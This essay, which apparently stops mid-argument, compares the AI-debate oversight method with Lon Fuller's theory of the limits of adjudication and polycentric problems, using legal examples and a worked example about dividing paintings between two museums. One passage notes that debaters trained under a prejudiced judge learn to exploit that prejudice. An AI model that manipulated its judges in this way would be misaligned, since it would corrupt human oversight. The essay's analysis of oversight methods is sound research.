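# Polycentric problems and the limits of courtroom argument as a model for AI debate

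## Courtroom argument and AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI system picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* and suggested legal argument as a useful analogy. Lawyers have long disagreed about which problems a trial can handle, and the analogy raises the same question about AI debate. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* that courts do badly with "polycentric" problems, whose parts interact so that the right answer on any one part depends on the answers on the others. Many questions that people might want AI systems to help with, such as what to value or which long-term strategy to follow, at first seem as if they could be polycentric.

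### Fuller's account of adjudication

Fuller (1902–1978) joined the Harvard law faculty in 1940 and stayed until the year he died. According to Harvard Law School's *Lon Luvois Fuller (1902-1978)*, his research covered contracts and the sociology of law, and his books include *The Morality of Law* (1964). He also did some labour arbitration, settling disputes between employers and unions as a neutral outsider.

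Fuller first circulated his essay on adjudication in 1957 to a discussion group at Harvard Law School. He revised it in 1959 for his own course and for a meeting of American law teachers, and wrote a third version for classroom use in 1961. He used parts of it in two articles and planned to expand it into a book, but the complete essay first appeared in the *Harvard Law Review* in December 1978, some months after his death.

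Fuller's essay centres on a definition of adjudication based on how the people affected by a decision take part in it. They present proofs and reasoned arguments to an impartial judge, and an institution guarantees them the chance to do so. Fuller rejects the seemingly more natural starting point, the judge, because many people judge impartially without adjudicating, including baseball umpires and livestock judges at agricultural fairs. A livestock judge may let an owner make the case for a cow but doesn't have to, and that would still be so if the Department of Agriculture employed the judge. The need for an impartial judge follows from the guaranteed opportunity to argue, because somebody has to receive the arguments and there is little point in presenting them to somebody who has already taken a side.

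Reasoned argument turns up in many other places, of course. What it lacks there is the guarantee. A campaigner may give the electorate excellent reasons and still have no assurance that anyone will listen, and Fuller remarks that the voter who falls asleep in front of the television does not deserve the condemnation due to a judge who sleeps through the arguments of counsel. The same holds for bargaining. One party to a contract can offer reasons, and the other can ignore them. (He allows a partial exception for the American legal duty to bargain in good faith in labour relations.)

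Fuller compares adjudication with contract and voting in terms of what we can reasonably demand of the result. A farmer with a surplus of potatoes and almost no onions might trade with a neighbour in the opposite position. Both would benefit, but if asked to defend the trade on general grounds, apart from their own interests, they would hardly understand the question. An election result needs even less such defence. Voters' preferences may be emotional and inarticulate, but the majority still prevails because it is the majority, and this gives social order a broad base of support. Fuller thinks this view of democracy is impoverished, but grants that it is partly true.

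A court's ruling has to meet a stricter test because the parties can take part only by arguing. They cannot vote on the outcome or walk away as they could from a bargain. If the decision is not even presented as resting on reasons, their participation is a farce. Fuller therefore writes that adjudication carries a "burden of rationality" that no other form of social ordering bears, and he considers this both its strength and its weakness. The reasons must also rest on a principle. Someone who demands a thing may be begging or threatening, but someone who claims a right to it appeals to a principle by which others can test the claim. Without such a principle, the two sides would have nothing to direct their arguments to.

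### How AI debate works

Irving and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate to address a difficulty in supervising AI systems. People can show a system how to do some tasks, such as labelling images. They cannot do other tasks themselves but can tell whether a system has done them well, as in the standard example of a robot's backflip. For a third kind of task, a person cannot recognise a good answer even on seeing it, because the flaws in bad answers are too subtle. A second system could point out a flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach something the person can judge.

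The basic version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater has won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Each debater therefore learns to make its own victory as probable as possible.

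The judge follows an ordinary instruction, such as to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". A single model can play both debaters and train against itself. This technique, self-play, had by then produced programs of superhuman strength at the board game Go. After training, the system can state its answer at the second step and stop, without running the debate. During training, a second model can learn to predict the human judges' verdicts and stand in for them most of the time.

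Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a choice of holiday. A person asks where to go, and the first debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The person learns little from this answer on its own, since there may be a better destination. The second debater, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and is now ahead. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can think of nothing more to say that could change the person's mind, and resigns.

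Two details of the example matter for later hopes and fears about debate. The first is when to stop. The judge may feel sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service. The judge's confidence at any given moment is therefore a poor sign that the debate is over. The debate ends when the debaters have nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The second detail is how much the debaters leave out. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. If Alice answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is a fine choice, because she had claimed that Alaska was best and Bob had found a sufficient answer to that claim.

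A debate is short because it follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments. The full reason why an answer is right may be the whole tree, with every point and counterpoint, which no person could read. Irving and colleagues claim that a single path is still good evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose the path. They compare this to Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, the self-taught program from Google DeepMind, is a good one, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out from that move and count the score at the end.

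Debate rests on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a debater who defends a false answer will sooner or later say something the opponent can expose, so both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question. Much of the later argument about debate concerns where it holds.

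They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The human judge is represented by a simple algorithm that must finish in a reasonable time ("polynomial time"), while the debaters have unlimited computing power. If one debater gives the judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can handle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check with the right evidence. If an opponent can reply, the judge can handle a harder class, and each further exchange adds another level. If the number of exchanges can grow in step with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, the same judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long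 it takes. Computer scientists generally believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

The result is a theorem about algorithms, and the paper applies it to people only by analogy. No real debater plays perfectly, and nobody has shown that a human judge behaves like the algorithm in the proof. The theorem does show that a judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what the judge can correctly decide.

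### What debate takes from the courtroom, and what it leaves

A simple lawsuit and the basic form of AI debate have the same structure. Two opposing sides present their cases to a passive judge, who does not investigate or draft a solution and must choose one side as the winner. The judge may also know much less than those who argue. Irving and colleagues note that this happens in legal argument, where experts explain their subject to judges and juries who have no training in it. They add that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth, and when it fails to, would help in designing debates for machines.

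Some differences between AI debate and courtroom argument are deliberate. A defendant's lawyer cannot argue for the plaintiff, but an AI debater may choose its own answer, including the one its opponent has chosen, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. The experiments in the 2018 paper do not follow this rule. They assign one debater to the truth and the other to a lie to see whether the honest one wins. A debater can also win by admitting ignorance, if it can show that the question is too hard to settle. It needs to find only one flaw in its opponent's case, whereas human competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the one-flaw rule is awkward when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the other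 side has overstated it.

More basic differences concern the purpose of the procedure. Litigants have their own interests and rights at stake, so the court owes them a hearing even if it doesn't change the outcome. AI debaters have no such claim. Alice gains if the judge prefers her, whether or not the person enjoys Alaska. Developers let the debaters argue because they expect true or useful answers to result, and if a procedure without argument gave equally good answers, dropping the debate would wrong neither debater. The judge's prejudice also has a different effect. In court it does an injustice to a litigant, but because an AI debater's motive to win comes entirely from the judge's verdicts, a prejudiced judge in training rewards the system, over many thousands of debates, for playing on the prejudice.

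Writers on AI safety have already proposed borrowing from courts in more detail, most clearly from the law of evidence. American federal trials generally admit relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Most of the remaining rules are exceptions, and many of them exist because jurors make predictable mistakes. A judge may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict second-hand reports of what somebody said outside the courtroom, and the use of a person's character to show how he acted on a particular day. The proposal is that designers of AI debate treat these rules as lessons from long experience with high-stakes argument before fallible human judges. They could train debaters not to make the kinds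 of argument that the rules exclude, or have a mediator screen them out before the judge sees them.

Courtroom argument may be an unreliable model for AI debate because courts serve ends besides truth, and their rules might have developed to suit those ends. The confidentiality of what clients tell their lawyers, for example, protects a relationship but keeps some facts from the court. Defenders of the comparison answer that such exceptions are few and that courts read them narrowly. Rules that developed for questions such as who fired a gun may also fit other questions poorly.

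The more important limit here concerns whether a dispute belongs in a trial at all. Rules of evidence determine which arguments reach the jury, but Fuller was asking about this earlier question. His test for any task was whether the proofs and arguments of those affected would still be meaningful if a court took it on, and he thought that for sufficiently polycentric tasks they would not. Whether AI debate inherits this failure depends largely on what goes wrong in the courtroom. If the harm is unfairness to people whom a ruling affects but who get no real hearing, the objection has little force against AI debate, whose debaters have no rights to lose, though it might still matter to people who must live with the answer. But if the trouble is that arguing over one point cannot lead a judge to a sound answer when that point depends on all the others, debate has the same trouble, and possibly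 a worse form of it, because a debate, unlike a trial, commits itself to a single line of argument.

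## What makes a problem polycentric

Fuller's warning covers only polycentric problems, so its scope depends on which problems count as polycentric. He took the word from *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), a book of essays by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, but used it rather differently.

### Polanyi's many centres

Polanyi came to the subject through a political quarrel. In the 1930s a group of British writers on science, inspired by the Soviet delegates to a congress in London, argued that governments should direct research towards practical social needs. Jacobs's *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* follows Polanyi's reply through a decade of essays. Polanyi held that order can arise in two ways. Someone with authority can assign each element its place, as an officer does with soldiers on parade, or the elements can settle among themselves, as water does when it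 fills a jug and comes to a level. Planning tends to work better for a small group, but Polanyi thought that very large numbers of elements could reach order only by adjusting to one another.

Polanyi saw mutual adjustment in markets, the common law and science. A producer who changes what he buys shifts prices, and other producers respond. A judge takes account of earlier rulings and adds one that later judges must consider. Scientists choose their own problems in light of what others have published, then try to persuade their colleagues.

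Polanyi's model of a polycentric problem, described in Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), was a framework of straight rods fastened together at the joints, with the top joint nailed to a support and a weight hanging below. To calculate the stress in any one rod, an engineer has to know how the load reaches it through all the others. The frame itself settles without any calculation, as each rod gives a little under the forces next to it. Polanyi pointed out that a person can find the answer in much the same way, by dealing with one centre at a time while treating the others as fixed, and then repeating the process. He thought this a perfect model of how independent people coordinate. An article in UP' Magazine gives some of his other examples, including the reflexes that keep a body upright and the making of a work of art.

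*A Post-Critical Science of Administration* (Wickstrom, 2017) quotes Polanyi's conclusion that society can manage a polycentric task only through a system of mutual adjustments. Polanyi estimated that if one office took over 100,000 businesses, the rate of adjustment, and production with it, would fall to one hundred-thousandth of its former level. That figure seems to assume that the central office can do no more adjusting than a single firm, which few planners would accept.

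For Polanyi, polycentricity depended on many decision-makers adjusting to one another. Fuller kept the interlocking task but dropped the requirement that many people work on it, and asked what happens when one judge must resolve all of it in a single case. This reverses Polanyi's favourite example, the common law, which he admired as a polycentric system that works through many judges over many generations. *Analogy Reversed* (2021) explains that, in Polanyi's view, each judge decides by anticipating what the legal community will accept, using a trained sense that the judge could not fully put into words.

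Fuller's famous spider web plainly descends from Polanyi's loaded frame, so Swaminathan goes too far in *What the Centipede Knows* by calling Fuller's use of "polycentric" "borrowed, but unrelated". But Swaminathan is right that the two men had different interests. Polanyi cared about the people who solve such problems together, while Fuller cared about the structure of the problems. In Fuller's sense, a problem can be polycentric even if one person decides it alone.

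### Fuller's examples

A New Yorker named Timken left her paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares", without saying which museum should get which. Although the two museums were friendly and the instruction was clear, Fuller calls the division polycentric because where one painting goes affects where every other should go. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. At a hearing on the right division, the lawyers would have no clear issue to argue about. Fuller thought a judge would be tempted to mediate, or to use the old rule for two brothers with an inheritance, in which the older divides it into what he regards as equal shares and the younger picks one.

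Fuller's second example is a socialist government that has courts set all wages and prices. Courts would be too slow, but he treats this as the lesser difficulty. A rise in the price of aluminium may change the demand for, and so the proper price of, thirty kinds of steel, twenty kinds of plastic and any number of woods and other metals, and each of those changes has effects of its own. Fuller gives some weight to the huge number of people affected, but more to the fact that the affected parties may change with the award. An increase of three cents a pound would have different repercussions from one of four or five, and each might require a new definition of the "parties affected". Window-frame makers, for example, might absorb an increase of three cents but switch to wood at five, which would give sawmill owners an interest in the case. So nobody can draw up a final list of the affected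 parties before the hearing, because the list depends on the award that the hearing is meant to settle.

Fuller compares a polycentric problem to a spider web. A pull on one strand spreads tension through the whole web in a complicated pattern. He calls the situation "many centered" because each crossing of strands is a separate centre that passes tension on. He adds that doubling the pull will probably not just double each tension but produce a different pattern, especially if a weak strand snaps. This makes the web harder to predict than Polanyi's frame. In a stiff frame under a modest load, doubling the weight roughly doubles the stress on every rod, so someone who has worked out the effects of one load has nearly worked out the next. In Fuller's web, someone who knows the effects of a small change still knows little about the effects of a large one.

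In the football example, the most everyday of the four, a tribunal hears arguments and assigns eleven players to their positions. Putting Jones in as quarterback would have one set of effects on the other ten, and putting him in as left end would have another. Even with excellent evidence about Jones, the tribunal would not know where to put him until it knew where the others would play.

### Henderson's test

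Fuller explained polycentric problems through examples and never gave a formal criterion. The American law professor James Henderson, who had applied Fuller's ideas to lawsuits over product design since the 1970s, came closer to giving one. In *A Process Perspective on Judicial Review* (2014), Henderson says that a problem's difficulty depends on how many variables the solver must consider and how interdependent they are. Variables are interdependent to the extent that considering any one of them means considering many or most of the others at the same time. A problem is polycentric when its variables are interdependent in this way.

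His example is the size of a car's fuel tank. The right capacity depends on fuel economy, weight and how it is distributed, available space, and safety, all of which also depend on one another. An engineer might enlarge the tank to make up for poor fuel economy, but the larger tank adds weight, which worsens fuel economy and changes the handling, and so affects safety.

Henderson calls the contrasting kind of problem "unicentric". In a unicentric problem, the solver can settle each part before moving to the next. For example, if several components contribute to the weight a structure can bear, finding the total is a unicentric problem as long as an engineer can determine the capacity of each component, even if the measuring is hard. A later step may depend on the result of an earlier one, but not the other way around. The fuel tank problem can't be solved in sequence like this, because whichever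 variable the engineer fixes first, she will find reasons to go back and change it when she works on the later ones.

### Dividing four paintings

A small version of the museums' problem, with invented numbers, shows how interdependence affects the answer. The Metropolitan (M) and the National Gallery (G) must each get two of four paintings, A, B, C and D. Each museum assigns a value to each painting on its own, and adds a bonus for owning both A and B or both C and D, perhaps because they form a pair.

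| | A | B | C | D | Bonus for A and B | Bonus for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

There are six ways to make the division. If a point for one museum counts the same as a point for the other, each division's total is the sum of the two museums' values.

| M receives | G receives | Value to M | Value to G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
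| C and D | A and B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A and B | C and D | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| A and C | B and D | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A and D | B and C | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B and C | A and D | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B and D | A and C | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The natural procedure is to give each painting to the museum that values it more. M values A and C more, and G values B and D more. All four findings are correct, but the resulting division yields only 20, ten less than the best one. In the best division, each museum gets one painting that the other values more when considering it alone.

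The four questions have no fixed answers. If M already has B, painting A is worth 9 to M (its single value of 5 plus the bonus of 4) and 4 to G. If G has B, painting A is worth 5 to M and 10 to G. So A should go to whichever museum has B, and B should go to whichever has A. An expert witness could testify truthfully and at length about the value of A to each museum without showing where A should go.

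The museums can miss a better division if they start from a reasonable one and improve it step by step. Suppose that M has A and B, and G has C and D, for a total of 26. M can exchange either of its paintings for either of G's, and the four possible exchanges lower the total to 20, 18, 18 or 16. Exchanging both pairs at once raises it to 30. Somebody who tried one exchange at a time and kept only the improvements would stop at 26 and have good evidence that it was the highest possible total, because every exchange they had tried lowered it.

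Polanyi's method of adjusting one centre at a time would get stuck in the same way. It succeeds on a stiff frame under a modest load because such a frame has only one position of rest, and repeated small corrections lead there. Other polycentric problems have several positions of rest, some much better than others. In the comments on the Club Troppo post, Paul Frijters doubted that the adjustment Polanyi described was efficient, since social systems react to change, but not always for the better. The example of the four paintings supports his doubt, because the division worth 26 is stable but four points below the best.

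The brothers' rule does no better if M follows it exactly. The only split M considers equal puts A with D and B with C, at 9 each, and the total is then 18 whichever pair G picks. If M instead offers A and B against C and D, G will take A and B, which it values at 15, over C and D, which it values at 13, and M keeps the pair it likes best. The rule produces the best result only when the dividing museum considers whole pairs and what the other museum will choose.

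With four paintings anybody can simply list the divisions and pick the best. Twenty paintings, ten to each museum, could go in 184,756 ways.

### Four things easily mistaken for polycentricity

Polycentric problems often involve many people, but the two museums show that they need not, and a problem can involve many people without any interdependence. Suppose an electricity company mistakenly adds the same twelve-dollar charge to the bills of 40,000 customers. Each customer is owed twelve dollars, regardless of what the others receive. Even *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012), a specialist survey of the concept's history, states Fuller's rule of thumb in terms of headcount, saying that the more parties an issue affects, the more likely a court is to err. Fuller himself said of the aluminium price that the number of parties was significant, but that the changing repercussions of each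 possible award were more fundamental.

Technical difficulty is also distinct from polycentricity. Deciding whether Renoir painted a particular canvas may require chemical analysis of the paint, a search through dealers' records and years of looking at brushwork, and the experts may never be sure. But the answer doesn't depend on what anybody decides about other paintings, and the investigators can examine the pigment, records and brushwork separately. Interdependence usually makes a problem harder, as Henderson says, but plenty of hard problems have none. The four-painting problem is polycentric even though it involves nothing more advanced than addition.

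Clashing values are perhaps the easiest of the four to mistake for polycentricity, because people describe both kinds of problem as having no right answer. Imagine a man whose dying friend made him promise to burn a single letter, which he now finds to be beautiful and of great interest to readers. He may agonise for years over whether the promise or the letter matters more, but he has only one decision to make, and no other decision depends on it. In the museum case, by contrast, M and G rank the six divisions in the same order, so nobody disagrees about anything, yet settling the paintings one by one still gives a poor result.

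The phrase "polycentric governance" also goes back to Polanyi's book, but its subject is different from Fuller's. The American political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom took up the word in the 1960s, during an argument over how to govern large cities. Reformers thought that a metropolitan area with dozens of overlapping towns, counties and special districts was chaotic and needed a single government. The Ostroms called such an area a polycentric political system, meaning one with many formally independent centres of decision, and argued that it could work well. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this on police services, beginning in Indianapolis, where they compared small independent departments with the big city force in similar neighbourhoods. They then studied other cities and carried out a large survey of residents. Aligica and Tarko report that, in these studies, areas with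 a mixture of small, medium and large departments generally did better than cities with only one or two large ones.

The Ostroms, like Polanyi, were describing who decides, whereas Fuller was describing the problem to be decided, and either kind of polycentricity can occur without the other. Three neighbouring towns that each set their own library's opening hours under the same county rules have a small form of polycentric governance, but one town's hours hardly affect what the next should choose. An architect designing a school alone has a thoroughly polycentric problem without polycentric governance. The two often occur together, because people whose decisions affect one another have reason to set up some way of adjusting them.

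### A matter of degree

Fuller warned against dividing problems into polycentric and non-polycentric ones. He wrote that "concealed polycentric elements" are probably present in almost everything that courts decide, a concession that his critics have used against him. But interdependence can be present and do no harm. If every bonus in the paintings example were half a point, the value of A would still depend on who had B. The two divisions that keep the pairs together would total 19, though, against 20 for the division that gives each painting to the museum that values it more, so arguing painting by painting would lead to the best answer. It therefore matters how strong the connections are compared with the reasons that bear on each part separately, as well as whether they exist.

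Fuller gives the example of a person injured at a level crossing who sues the railway, and a court that holds the railway negligent for not building an underpass there. If nothing distinguishes this crossing from the others on the line, the same reasoning applies to all of them. It may also be clear from the statistics that building underpasses along the whole line would kill more people, through blasting accidents for example, than relying on "Stop, Look & Listen" signs. In that case, Fuller says, the court has produced an inept solution to a polycentric problem, and a suit by one injured person against one railway cannot bring all the elements of that problem before the court.

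This is an odd example by Henderson's test. The number of deaths from blasting at one crossing does not obviously depend on whether the railway digs at the next, and if the crossings really are alike, a court with good figures for one would have good figures for all. The crossings are connected mostly by the law, because courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, so a decision about one crossing is in effect a decision about the line. Fuller says precedent is one way polycentric elements enter an ordinary case, and he thinks courts can absorb many of them if they read earlier rulings liberally and reformulate them as unforeseen problems come up. On this point he is close to Polanyi, with judges adjusting to one another over time. Courts that read precedents literally have less room to adjust, so the limits of adjudication are narrower for them.

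Fuller therefore asks in each case whether the polycentric elements have become "so significant and predominant" that adjudication has reached its proper limits. He gives no way of measuring this.

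## Why Fuller thought adjudication fails on polycentric problems

Since Fuller offers no measure of how much interdependence is too much, his case for a limit depends on his account of what interdependence does to a hearing. He never set it out as a formal argument, but it has four steps:

1. Adjudication is a way of deciding in which the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, with a guarantee that the judge will attend to them.
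2. Taking part in this way means something only if the decision answers to reasons and there is an issue at which the parties can aim their arguments.
3. In a polycentric problem no separate issue stands still while the parties argue about it, and the list of affected parties may change with each possible award.
4. The parties' proofs and arguments therefore lose their meaning, and a procedure defined by them fails.

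### Defining adjudication by the hearing

The first step may seem to settle too much by definition. If adjudication means deciding on the parties' proofs and arguments, a judge who inspects the Timken paintings himself, telephones the curators and drafts a division has stopped adjudicating rather than adjudicated badly. The definition alone does not show whether he should have stopped.

Fuller's fullest surviving discussion of the practical side is *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator*, a 1962 paper for labour arbitrators. He accepts there that courts already do work that is not adjudication in his sense, such as supervising insolvent businesses and setting up procedures for admission to the bar. He also accepts that in a dire emergency, or under a clear constitutional command, a court may have to do its best with a polycentric problem. He claims only that a court cannot solve such a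 problem within the restraints that normally bind a judge.

The definition is therefore justified only if it explains those restraints, and it explains them rather well. Besides impartiality, it accounts for the ban on private meetings. If the judge meets one side alone, the other doesn't know what it has to answer. Meeting each side in turn doesn't solve this, because both must then rely on the judge's candour and intelligence to learn what the other said. Fuller also thinks a judge's silence can spoil a hearing, since nobody can argue effectively without some idea of what is troubling the judge. This result of the definition is less expected, because Americans tend to picture a good judge as a silent umpire. Fuller advises arbitrators to say, towards the end, which arguments they find hard to support or to answer, and to sum up each side's case so that the parties can correct it.

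### Something to argue from, and something to argue about

The second step contains two conditions that are easy to confuse. Fuller's employee who wants a raise illustrates the first. He can tell his boss that Joe, who is no better a worker, just got a raise. He can also offer to take on extra duties, or plead that his family needs the money. Before an arbitrator, he can't bargain or beg. He needs a principle that gives him a claim, such as equal pay for equal work, and if no rule or agreement provides one, he has no basis for his argument. Henderson goes further, arguing that litigants whose case rests on a vague standard of fairness or reasonableness become supplicants, and that it is something of a sham for a judge to listen to arguments he does not feel bound to take seriously.

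Fuller is blunter in the 1962 paper. He writes that where no standard exists, a roll of the dice would be about as rational as a decision, and "One cannot join issue in an intellectual void." But he doubts that arbitrators often face this problem. In a dispute under an existing labour contract, the contract is the standard. An arbitrator setting wages for a new contract is more likely to have too many standards than too few. Fuller mentions a suggestion by the arbitrator George Taylor that the parties write the criteria into the agreement that sends the case to arbitration.

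"Only if" also looks too strong. Henderson concedes that a plaintiff whom a strict rule would shut out would rather be heard as a beggar under a vague standard than not be heard at all. A hearing that cannot compel a result may still move the judge, so participation can still have some meaning, though much less.

The employee's problem is not polycentric, though. His raise might affect nobody else's pay, and a clear rule would settle his question at once. The second condition, an issue to argue about, can fail even where there are plenty of good standards. Fuller's example is a bridge. Building one is a rational activity, but nobody can rationally argue that Girder A should meet Girder B at eighteen degrees without considering the whole structure. The engineers have excellent principles, but they cannot settle the angle as a separate question.

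### Why the issue will not stand still

Fuller starts with cases that suit adjudication. In one, an employee claims a week's vacation and the company says he is entitled to none, so the arbitrator has to say yes or no. In another, a plaintiff asks for $10,000 in damages, the defendant argues for zero, and the court can award any amount in between. Courts can also combine the two kinds of answer, deciding whether a dismissed worker should get his job back and then how much back pay he is owed. The question of how to divide the Timken paintings has neither kind of answer. Fuller describes the possible divisions as scattered over a checkerboard, with the best perhaps only a few moves from the worst.

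Damages cases differ from the painting example because damages lie along a line, so each argument has a direction. Proof of a broken arm pushes the award up and proof that the plaintiff was careless pushes it down, whatever the judge makes of the rest of the evidence. Proof that the Metropolitan prizes painting A has no constant direction, because its effect depends on who gets B. The number of possible answers doesn't explain the difference, since a judge awarding damages in whole dollars has 10,001 choices, while the four-painting example had six. In that example, one swap separates the best division, worth 30, from the worst, worth 16. A judge who had reached the worst could not tell from the lawyers' evidence about each painting alone that this swap would produce the best.

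Fuller's closest parallel to the Timken will in labour arbitration is a factory whose wage scale is out of balance. Union and management set aside a fund, equal to perhaps five cents an hour for everyone, to raise pay for some jobs more than others. If they can't agree on the amounts, an arbitrator must decide. A larger raise for one job leaves less for the others, so any agreements on particular jobs lapse if the two sides can't agree on the whole plan, and the arbitrator usually has to start from scratch.

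This third step has a weak point in practice because a court could treat each complete answer as an issue. Fuller considers this and replies that the judge would have to set out an almost endless series of divisions and direct the parties to address each in turn. That is true of a large collection, but with four paintings a judge could hear argument on all six divisions in an afternoon. The obstacle is the number of possible answers, so a procedure might avoid it by cutting them down to a few whole proposals before anyone argues.

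The third step's claim that the parties change applies to fewer cases than its claim that the issues change. It holds for the price of aluminium but not for the museums, because the same two institutions are affected however the paintings are divided, and both are already in court.

The fourth step also claims a little more than the others support. Even in a polycentric case, the parties can tell a judge useful things, such as that the Gallery has no Bellows, or that a new furnace has made one job much harder. Fuller himself wants the arbitrator of the factory's wage scale to begin with a general education in its problems. But the parties can't show, one item at a time, how the judge should decide, so their arguments can inform the result but not determine it. Fuller says meaningful participation would be "virtually impossible" for the museums, which leaves a gap between difficulty and impossibility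 that later writers have explored.

### What happens when judges try anyway

Fuller thought three things can happen when a judge takes on a polycentric problem, sometimes all in the same case. The first, as Mbazira explains in *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights* (2008), is that the solution fails because unforeseen repercussions make the decision unworkable, and people ignore it or the court withdraws or modifies it, perhaps repeatedly. An outsider would readily notice only this one of the three.

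The second consequence is that the judge gives up judicial restraint. He tries out solutions on the parties in private after the hearing, consults people who were never represented at it, and guesses at facts that nobody has proved. Stefan Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity – A Fatal Objection to the Adjudication of Environmental Rights?*, treats the consultations and the guesses as separate consequences, and so counts four in total. The judge may well reach a better answer this way, but the parties lose the chance, which the hearing had guaranteed them, to know and answer what is influencing him.

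Third, the judge rewrites the problem until it fits the procedure. Fuller gives the example of a factory where an arbitrator may review promotions. The arbitrator can't sensibly decide whether Jones deserved to become a machinist more than anyone else in the workforce, or whether another job would have suited Jones better. But if the company must post each vacancy and the arbitrator considers only those who applied, he can hear argument on the question. Here the parties rewrote the problem in advance and in the open, which seems harmless and even wise.

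The danger is greater when the judge does this without saying so. Faced with the Timken will, a judge might take "equal shares" to mean equal market value, and lawyers could then call appraisers and cross-examine them. But Fuller points out that the museums also needed the pictures that would best supplement their large existing collections, which a hearing on prices would hardly address. The judge could also make the case triable by asking which museum values each painting more, but in the four-painting example this leads to 20 when 30 was available. In such cases the parties participate fully and the judge behaves impeccably, so an observer who checks only the quality of the hearing will not notice that the answer is poor.

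Fuller thought judges had options besides silently improvising or refusing to decide. For the factory's wage scale he suggested, among other devices, that the arbitrator issue a tentative award and order both sides to show why it should not become final, which would give them a complete plan to criticise. He acknowledged that a complicated wage scale might need a series of tentative awards, and that workers who saw a raise in the first version would resist losing it in the second, even if the plan as a whole required it.

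### Managerial direction and contract

Fuller sees only two suitable methods for solving polycentric problems, managerial direction and contract (which he also calls reciprocity). He didn't think voting would work. People can elect a president, but he remarks that they can't usefully vote on how to deploy troops against an attack or on the cheapest way to build a bridge. In his view, majority rule can adjust many interests to one another only when the voters also make deals. He therefore includes legislatures under contract, a step that Theil finds curious.

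Managerial direction has advantages because managers have more freedom than judges. A football coach can assign all eleven players at once, ask any of them in private how a position suits him, and try Jones at quarterback on Monday and move him on Thursday. He doesn't have to justify each assignment separately. Much of this would be misconduct in a judge, but the coach breaks no promise because the players were never guaranteed a hearing.

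Contract lets the parties make the adjustments themselves. Fuller says that mediators, who help others bargain, should aim for an optimum settlement, in which each side gives up what it values less in return for what it values more. The museums did settle by agreement, through a fairly complex procedure designed to meet the needs of both. Bargaining also depends on different facts than adjudication does. An arbitrator who privately learns that a union would be glad to see a troublesome member dismissed ought to ignore it, but for a mediator it may be the key to the whole settlement.

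In the 1962 paper, Fuller adds that agreements are easier to change than awards. He cites the arbitrator William Simkin, who believed, though he had no statistics, that companies and unions would revise their own contracts more readily than an arbitrator's award. Fuller calls this resistance to change the "moral inertia" of an award and traces it to a deep human faith, or hope, that some ways of settling disputes are intrinsically right. Awards also tend to spread. An adjudicated wage can come to look like the right wage and be adopted in factories with quite different circumstances, while a wage won by a strike is easier to confine. Both tendencies are particularly harmful in polycentric problems, where every part may need readjusting as the others change.

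These are good reasons to expect a manager or a bargain to have fewer handicaps than a court, but they don't show that either will succeed, and some of Fuller's own examples suggest they may not. Two friendly museums are an easy case for contract, but he says that union and management are extremely unlikely to agree on most jobs in the unbalanced wage scale, because the task is polycentric. Bargaining also doesn't require a result to be defensible on general grounds. *Litigation, Bargaining, and Regulation* (1979) calls pure bargaining rational only in the narrow sense that it reflects the participants' calculated interests. It places many mixed forms between pure bargaining and adjudication, including arbitration in which the parties choose some of the arbitrators. Polanyi had argued that no central office could manage all the interlocking decisions in an economy, so replacing Fuller's price-setting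 courts with a price-setting ministry might help only a little.

Theil makes a related objection, that unintended consequences and guesses about facts affect every way of making decisions, and that markets serve people badly when bargaining power is very unequal. He finds no clear evidence that courts do worse than the alternatives on polycentric problems. A defender of Fuller can reply that a manager is allowed to correct a wrong guess by asking around and trying again, whereas a judge who does so breaks the rules of his office. But this shows only that managers have more freedom than judges, and whether they use it well has to be judged case by case.

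### Unfairness and inaccuracy

Fuller's argument can be read as a complaint about fairness and as one about accuracy. On the fairness reading, a court that decides a polycentric problem wrongs people by binding them without truly hearing them. On the accuracy reading, arguing over separate points does not lead to good answers, whoever gets to argue.

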